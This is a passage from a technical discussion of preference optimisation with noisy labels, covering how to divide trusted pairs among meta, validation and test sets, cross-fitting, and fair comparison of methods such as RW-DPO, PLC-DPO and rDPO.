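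Trusted labels can also help estimate the noise separately for each example. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback on single responses, such as a like or a click, instead of comparisons between pairs. A network predicts two error rates for each response, and the method uses a few clean labels to adjust the network until the corrected labels have the same distribution across different kinds of response as the clean ones. Pan and colleagues report better results than other noise-correction methods, but the comparison includes the most important baseline here only if one of those methods also trains on the clean labels.

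The baseline from *Weaker Than You Think* also applies to preference training, although the paper's numbers probably don't. It takes one short extra stage of training, and a reweighting method that can't beat it isn't a good use of trusted pairs.

### Three divisions of the 2,000 pairs

The value of each additional validation pair falls quickly as the validation set grows. The table uses the earlier example of 50 settings, where true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point and any two models disagree on 10% of pairs. It shows how much more accurate the chosen model is, on average, than one picked at random.

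| Clean validation pairs | True gain from choosing, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 250 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 |

The first 100 validation pairs add 0.9 points, while the next 1,900 add only 1.1. A team with 500 validation pairs should move 250 of them to training or the meta set only if they would add more than about 0.3 points there. If the crowd's errors are mostly random, a large noisy validation set could free even more trusted pairs.

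Test pairs don't improve the model, so their number should depend on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. A common standard is to detect a real difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of declaring one when there is none. This requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. If two models disagree on a share d of the n test pairs, the smallest difference that meets the standard is

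2.8 × √(d/n)

With d = 10% and n = 1,000, it is 2.8 percentage points.

Three possible divisions show the trade-off.

| Division | Meta set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly learning | 1,200 | 300 | 500 |
| Balanced | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Mostly testing | 250 | 250 | 1,500 |

The next table shows the precision each division provides. The flip rate is 25%, the test accuracy is 70%, and any two models disagree on 10% of pairs.

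| | Mostly learning | Balanced | Mostly testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the flip rate | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Chance of choosing the better of two models 2 points apart | 86% | 92% | 84% |
| 95% margin of error on one test score | ±4.0 points | ±2.8 points | ±2.3 points |
| Smallest difference the test can detect | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |

Tripling the test set from 500 to 1,500 pairs lowers the smallest detectable difference only from 4.0 points to 2.3. Using all 2,000 pairs for testing would lower it to 2.0 points, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 7,800 pairs. Models trained by quite different methods may disagree on 20% of pairs instead of 10%, which would raise every figure in the last row by about 40%. The smallest detectable difference for the balanced division would then be 4.0 points.

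These figures are for ranking existing responses. Comparing win rates would require judges to read the new models' responses, and those extra judgements count toward the trusted budget.

The balanced division is a reasonable default if the team needs a meta set. Estimating a single flip rate doesn't take 1,200 pairs, though a weighting network might benefit from that many. No formula predicts that benefit, and the team would struggle to measure it with 300 validation pairs. The team would do better to start without a meta set, keeping 1,000 pairs for the test and using the other 1,000 first to choose settings and then to fine-tune the chosen model. If it only needs to estimate the flip rate, 200 or 300 of the non-test pairs are enough for a rough value.

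### Cross-fitting

A fixed division uses each pair for only one purpose, so learning and tuning each use only half of the pairs not reserved for testing. Cross-fitting, a statistical technique, uses each half for both purposes in turn. In the balanced division, the team would set aside the 1,000 test pairs and split the rest into two folds of 500, A and B.

1. For each setting, learn the example weights on A, train the model on the weighted noisy pairs, and score it on B.
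2. Start again with the same setting, learn the weights on B, and score the new model on A.
3. Average the two scores, and choose the setting with the highest average.

Every trusted pair is used for both training and choosing settings, but no model is validated on pairs it was trained on. The effective validation set grows from 500 to 1,000 pairs. If training varies little from run to run, the chance of choosing the better of two settings that differ by two points rises from 92% to about 98%, and the average gain from choosing among 50 settings rises from 1.6 points to 1.8.

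Swapping the folds requires a second training run for every setting, so 50 settings take 100 runs. With five folds, each model could learn its weights from 800 pairs and be scored on the other 200, but the search would take 250 runs. For a language model, 0.2 points of accuracy may not justify the extra runs. Running all 50 settings once and swapping the folds only for the best five takes 55 runs. The first scores of those five are biased upwards because they were used for selection, so the final choice should rely more on the new scores.

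Cross-fitting also makes the scores from the two rounds dependent, because a pair in A affects the model scored on B in the first round and helps score a different model in the second. Treating the scores as 1,000 independent results can make the average look more certain than it is. The winning average still contains selection bias, and unlike nested cross-validation, this procedure doesn't measure the whole method on pairs left out of every choice, so the team still needs its test set.

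At the end, the team has two models for the winning setting, each with weights learned from only half the pairs. It could use either one or train a final model with all 1,000 pairs.

### Retraining after selection

Once the team has chosen its settings, it can add the validation pairs to the meta set, learn the weights again with those settings, and train a final model. In the balanced division, this doubles the meta set from 500 pairs to 1,000 and reduces the standard error of the flip rate from 1.9 points to 1.4. Reusing the pairs takes only one more training run and works with or without cross-fitting.

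The two-stage approach in *Weaker Than You Think* reuses clean examples in much the same way, first to choose a model and then to fine-tune it. The reuse doesn't inflate the reported result, because neither stage uses the test examples.

After pooling, however, the test set is the only trusted data left for checking the final run. The test will reveal a training failure, but if the team then changes a setting in response, it has turned its test set into a validation set. The team also can't choose a new stopping point, so it has to reuse the old number of steps or fix a number in advance, as Zhu and colleagues did. Holding back 100 of the pairs would allow a crude check for serious failures.

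The best settings may also change with the size of the meta set. A penalty on the weights that is right for 500 pairs might be stronger than needed for 1,000. Five-fold cross-fitting reduces this problem because its models already learn from 800 of the 1,000 pairs during the search. With two folds they learn from only 500, so retraining on the full set doubles the number of pairs. If the meta set is used only to estimate a flip rate, the best settings usually change little and the old ones should still work.

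The team should test only the retrained model and report that score, even if it suspects that the earlier model was better. It could then retrain again on all 2,000 pairs before releasing the model. That would probably help slightly, but the reported score would be for the tested model, not the released one, and no trusted pairs would be left to test whether the released model is as good.

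## Comparing methods that use different amounts of trusted data

Published win rates are hard to compare because methods often use different amounts of trusted data. One method might score 62% after its developers used 256 trusted pairs to learn weights and 500 more to choose among 20 settings. Another might score 60% at its default setting with no trusted pairs. A team can't tell from these two figures which method to use, since the second might reach 64% with the same 756 pairs.

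### What to equalise or report

The number of trusted pairs each method uses matters most, and this count should include pairs used for early stopping or for choosing a threshold. Test pairs can be reported separately, because every method should use the same ones.

A method that is given the flip rate is in effect using trusted labels that nobody has counted. Researchers who flip a known share of the labels can give that exact share to rDPO or cDPO, the two losses that need an assumed rate, but a real team has to estimate it from checked pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points takes about 250 checked pairs, and one accurate to within one point takes about 6,100. The share that researchers supply is also too low, because it leaves out errors that were already in the dataset.

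A comparison should also report how many settings the researchers tried for each method, which data they used to choose among them, and how much computation the search took. Researchers often can't give two methods both the same number of settings and the same amount of computation. If a reweighting method takes three times as long to train as DPO, ten reweighting runs take as long as 30 DPO runs. PLC-DPO doesn't have this problem because it trains about as fast as DPO, taking 377 seconds for 110 steps compared with 378 for DPO.

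### Tuning every method on the same clean labels

In October 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* introduced RW-DPO, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each noisy pair without trusted labels. A pair keeps its full weight unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount, the cut. A weight of 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. A second setting, the saturation weight, controls whether full reversal is possible.

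The paper's simulations used small linear models with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. A random 20% of the comparisons kept their correct labels and formed a validation set. The researchers tuned every robust method by log loss on this set. They then measured the distance between the estimated and true parameters, relative to the size of the true ones. The table gives this error, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. In the last column, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

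| Method | Settings tried | Random flips | Feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| rDPO | 3–7 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Exact likelihood with one flip rate | 3–7 | 0.385 | 0.530 |
| Dropping the least likely comparisons | 3–7 | 0.410 | 0.560 |
| A separate offset for each comparison | 3–7 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| PLC-DPO | 3 | 0.394 | 0.536 |
| RW-DPO, all settings | 18 | 0.381 | 0.526 |
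| RW-DPO, six cuts | 6 | 0.393 | 0.531 |
| RW-DPO, three cuts | 3 | 0.420 | 0.534 |

RW-DPO has the lowest error when it can choose from 18 settings. With six, it roughly ties with two other methods under random flips and falls behind the exact likelihood. With three, it has a higher error than every other robust method under random flips, but a lower error than most of them under feature-dependent flips. The researchers measured error against the true parameters, so selection bias doesn't explain these differences. The larger search found better settings but took more runs. A linear model trains quickly enough for 18 attempts, whereas the researchers considered only three cuts for the language model. They acknowledge that those three cuts do worse than several tuned baselines in simulation, and they recommend a wider set.

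The clean validation set was also very large relative to the noisy data, with one clean comparison for every four noisy ones. By the measure used earlier for rDPO, four noisy pairs are worth 0.64 clean ones at a 30% flip rate and 0.16 at 40%. The validation set therefore contained more information than the training set at both rates, and about six times as much at 40%. The paper doesn't test the baseline that Zhu and colleagues recommend, which here would be ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on these clean labels. That baseline could well have performed better at high flip rates.

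### Unequal help on a language model

For the language-model experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preference labels come from AI ratings. They flipped up to 30% of the labels and trained the model with each method for two passes over the data, using three random seeds. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over the seeds.

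| Method | Source of its setting | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None needed | 50.0 ± 1.1 | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 41.7 ± 1.8 | 34.5 ± 0.2 |
| rDPO | True rate of added flips | – | 49.4 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 40.0 ± 1.3 |
| cDPO | True rate of added flips | – | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 36.6 ± 0.8 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| PLC-DPO | Released preset | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 54.0 ± 1.8 |
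| RW-DPO | Validation on one run | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 1.2 | 53.7 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 2.9 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO are indistinguishable. Their largest gap on flipped data is 1.1 points, at 30% flips, where the standard error of the difference is about two points. Both beat rDPO at that rate by much more than seed variation can explain.

The researchers chose RW-DPO's cut on a single run with 20% flips and used it everywhere else. The validation log loss was 0.615 for a cut of 0.85 and 0.619 for a cut of 1. They tried the third candidate, 1.25, only after the main experiments, and its loss was 0.617. The three models' win rates on that run were within 0.1 points of each other, so the choice made almost no difference. A cut of 0.5 had a win rate about three points lower, though they used it for a separate set of one-pass results. They kept the same PLC-DPO preset for both training lengths.

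*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes the language model's test set as clean but doesn't say whether the validation set was clean too. The losses suggest that it was, since the chosen model's log loss was 0.615 on the validation set and 0.660 on the test set. Random flips normally raise the log loss of a model that favours the better response on average, so a validation set with 20% of its labels flipped should have had the higher loss. However, the two sets might differ by chance. If the validation labels were clean, RW-DPO had trusted labels that PLC-DPO didn't use, although the tiny differences between RW-DPO's candidates suggest that these labels helped very little.

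rDPO and cDPO were both given the true flip rate, but using it lowered cDPO's win rate to about four points below DPO's. A team that tuned the assumed rate by win rate could have avoided this loss by setting it to zero, which makes cDPO identical to DPO. A team that tuned it by accuracy would probably have kept a nonzero rate, because cDPO averaged 66.2% on the clean test pairs, compared with 65.2% for DPO. A fair comparison therefore needs the right measure for choosing settings as well as enough labels.

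Shared training settings can distort a ranking too. Every method trained for the same number of passes, with the same learning rate and β, which came from PLC-DPO's setup. With no added flips, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO led DPO by about 11 points after one pass but by only 3 or 4 after two. Both methods may learn faster than DPO at these settings. If so, a higher learning rate or longer training could help DPO catch up, and part of the lead would come from faster learning rather than from correcting noise.

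The location of the corrections supports the same conclusion. Flipped pairs received 26% to 51% of RW-DPO's corrections, which is 1.7 to 2.6 times their share of the data. When the researchers recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections from its final models, the corrections were spread as if at random over flipped and unflipped pairs. Yet the two methods had the same average win rate. A high win rate can have causes other than fixed labels, so a developer has to check the labels to know whether a method fixes them.

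### How PLC-DPO got its preset

*PLC-DPO* (August 2026) combines its method's six main settings into conservative, balanced and aggressive presets. The aggressive preset corrects labels earlier and more strongly, and the paper uses it for all the main results to avoid tuning on each benchmark separately. However, the paper doesn't describe a validation set for choosing among the presets. It compares them on the same benchmarks as the main results, so those scores may have influenced the choice.

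The paper's sweeps suggest any such benefit was small. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B 24 times, changing one setting at a time, and averaged each run's win rates against DPO across three benchmarks. These averages ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%, with a mean of 59.3%. The aggressive preset scored 58.3%, slightly below the mean, so the researchers clearly didn't search for the highest score on these benchmarks.

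Much of the range could be luck. Using plain DPO for the first 0, 3, 7, 15 and 30% of training gave win rates of 57.9, 61.6, 58.3, 64.4 and 59.1%. A real effect would probably change more smoothly. In a separate test with three seeds, PLC-DPO's standard deviation was 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, 1.6 on UltraFeedback and 7.0 on Vicuna, which has only 80 prompts. If these variations are independent, the standard deviation of the three-benchmark average is about 2.4 points. The best of 24 equally good settings would then beat the mean by about 4.7 points by luck, and the actual lead was 5.1. Some of the differences may still be real, since three weaker correction strengths all scored around 55%.

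The competing methods used the settings recommended in their own papers and the same training setup as PLC-DPO. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method, listed as rDPO, won 55.5%. The rDPO baseline is hard to interpret because the paper cited for it is about response length and isn't the one by Chowdhury and colleagues that introduced rDPO.

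A fixed setting can matter a lot for ROPO, which down-weights or removes suspicious pairs. On UltraFeedback, it averaged 59.6%, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%. On Nectar, a second dataset, its average across three benchmarks was only 25.9% with the original labels but 69.3% with 30% of them flipped, close to PLC-DPO's 72.3%. ROPO's standard settings seem to remove too much when the data is fairly clean. Tuning on a few hundred trusted validation pairs might have been enough to reveal this and lead to a gentler setting. The comparison supports using PLC-DPO when no tuning is possible, but it doesn't show that PLC-DPO would beat a tuned ROPO.

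### A listwise study with noisy training labels

A listwise method learns from a ranking of several responses instead of a choice between two. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. Their loss gives weight 1 − ρ to the recorded ranking and weight ρ to the ranking that is least plausible under the current model, so a larger ρ means more caution. They scored each model by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

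They compared this method with two robust versions of DPO, TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO. To choose one setting for each, they swapped the two closest neighbouring responses in 40% of the training rankings and tried five values on Qwen3-0.6B. They call this a noisy development condition, but the rankings used for evaluation were always clean, so the study doesn't test whether noisy validation labels are good enough.

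The best scores in the two sweeps, 0.270 and 0.267, also appear in the main results for that condition. Wu and colleagues most likely used the same held-out set to choose the settings and to report the result. They also ran both sweeps with clean training labels, which they report as a check and didn't use for selection. Those sweeps would have led to the same choices.

KLDPO's best value was the largest one tried, so an even larger value might have done better. The gain would probably have been small, because larger values bring KLDPO closer to ordinary DPO, which scored 0.266 in the same condition. The researchers then reused both settings on Qwen3-8B and under more severe noise that moved a lower-ranked response to first place. This saves a lot of computation, but the baselines' settings may not suit the larger model or the more severe noise.

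The main results include the new method at two values of ρ, 0.05 and 0.10, but each robust DPO baseline at only one. In the development condition, ρ = 0.05 scored 0.274, and the same listwise loss without the robust term scored 0.268. With clean training labels, ρ = 0.10 scored 0.284 in the main results but 0.261 in the separate sweep. The study doesn't explain this difference of 0.023, which may come from a new training run or a different evaluation set. It is nearly four times the method's 0.006 lead in the development condition. Under the most severe noise, the gain is larger and more likely to be real, with scores rising from 0.119 to 0.154 on the small model and from 0.103 to 0.146 on the large one.

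### Four ways to compare methods

One option is to tune every method on the same clean validation set, as in the RW-DPO simulations. This favours methods with several sensitive settings, because clean labels let the researchers find good values for all of them. A method that learns from trusted pairs has to take them from the same total, or it will use more trusted data than the others. A team with that many trusted pairs can use the comparison to choose a method, but not to judge whether the pairs were worth buying.

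Tuning every method on noisy validation labels compares the methods as a team with no trusted pairs would use them. It favours methods with few settings and can also favour methods that don't correct for the noise. For the earlier pair, with a true preference of 0.90, a flip rate of 25% and an observed preference of 0.70, the table gives the expected log loss at the probability each method targets.

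| Method | Target probability | Clean log loss | Noisy log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| cDPO | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

rDPO is best on clean labels and worst on noisy ones. No method can beat DPO's target on noisy log loss, because DPO aims for exactly the probability that the noisy labels have. A team that tuned rDPO's assumed flip rate this way would tend to choose zero. Accuracy doesn't penalise rDPO for its confidence, but on this pair it couldn't separate the methods either, since all three rank the responses correctly.

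Researchers can also skip tuning and run every method at its published defaults, which shows what a team would get by downloading the code and running it once. This favours methods that work over a wide range of settings, and methods whose developers worked with similar models and data. The developers may have used many labels to choose those defaults. This doesn't matter to a team whose dataset played no part in the choice, but it matters a good deal if the defaults were chosen on the same benchmark used for the comparison.

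The most informative comparison plots each method's performance against its trusted budget, for example at 0, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. Each method may divide the budget in any way. A method that works well without trusted labels will start high, but one that learns from them may overtake it. Zhang and colleagues' crossover points and Mallen and Belrose's experiments with cheap and expensive labels are earlier examples from classification. A team can see from the curve which method to use with its current budget and how much it would gain from checking more pairs.

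These curves don't always require new training runs at each budget. If a method uses trusted pairs only for validation, researchers can train one model for each setting and choose among the same models with 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs, so ten settings take ten runs in total. A reweighting method also uses the trusted pairs in training, so it needs ten new runs at each of the three budgets, or 30 in total. For both methods, researchers should average the results over several random draws of the smaller sets, since a single draw of 250 pairs may be unrepresentative.

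| Protocol | Methods it tends to favour | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same clean validation set | Those with several sensitive settings | Which method is best with this many trusted pairs? |
| Same noisy validation set | Those with few settings, or that correct little | Which is best without trusted pairs? |
| Published defaults | Those with forgiving settings or familiar data | Which is best without tuning? |
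| Curve over budgets | None consistently | Which is best at each budget, and are more trusted pairs worth buying? |

The RW-DPO language-model experiment mixes several of these protocols. PLC-DPO runs at its default, RW-DPO is tuned with a small search, and rDPO and cDPO receive the true flip rate. The experiment suggests that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO work well, but it doesn't cleanly answer any of the questions in the table. A team that already has trusted pairs would learn most from comparing methods on the amount of trusted data it has, with one method at its published default as a reference.

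### From the first split to the test

The team in the running example could compare methods on its own data as follows.

1. Choose the methods, the measure of success and the range of settings before training anything. If the goal is better writing, choose settings by win rate on validation prompts and use accuracy as a check.
2. Group the data by prompt, put near-duplicate prompts in the same group, and assign each group to a single split. Draw groups at random so that the trusted splits remain representative.
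3. Set aside 1,000 trusted pairs as the test set, and don't look at any scores on them.
4. Give each tuned method the other 1,000 trusted pairs. Let it divide them between learning and validation, and estimate any flip rate from these pairs alone.
5. Give the tuned methods the same amount of computation for their searches. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
6. Fix the settings and the number of training steps. Train each chosen method with three new seeds, then fine-tune every tuned method for the same fixed number of steps on the 1,000 non-test pairs.
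7. Run all the final models on the test set once. Report every method and every seed, including failures.

Ordinary DPO followed by fine-tuning is the required baseline. Because every tuned method ends with the same fine-tuning stage, the comparison shows whether a robust loss or learned weights add any benefit beyond fine-tuning. The next table gives the details of the design, assuming that a reweighting run takes three times as much computation as a DPO run. It lists computation in DPO runs, excluding the short fine-tuning stage.

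| | DPO | rDPO | Bilevel reweighting | PLC-DPO preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training pairs | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Trusted pairs for noise or weights | 0 | 250 | 500 | 0 |
| Trusted pairs for validation | 1,000 | 750 | 500 | 0 |
| Trusted pairs reused for fine-tuning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Trusted pairs used before the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shared test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
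| Flip rate | Not used | Estimated, 25% ± 5 points | Not used | Not used |
| Settings tried | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Data used to choose settings | Clean validation | Clean validation | Clean validation | Published preset |
| Computation for the search | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Computation for three final runs | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

If all four methods were equally good and any two models disagreed on 10% of the 1,000 test pairs, the highest measured accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points too high on average. The team should therefore report all four scores even if it plans to use only the winner.

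Win rates may need more seeds than accuracy does. In the RW-DPO experiments, the standard deviation over seeds after two passes never exceeded 0.6 points for accuracy but reached 2.9 points for win rates. If the standard deviation of a win rate is two points, a comparison with three seeds per method can reliably detect only differences of at least about 4.6 points, even with unlimited test prompts. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 16 seeds per method. If people judge the new responses, the table should include a line for those judgements.
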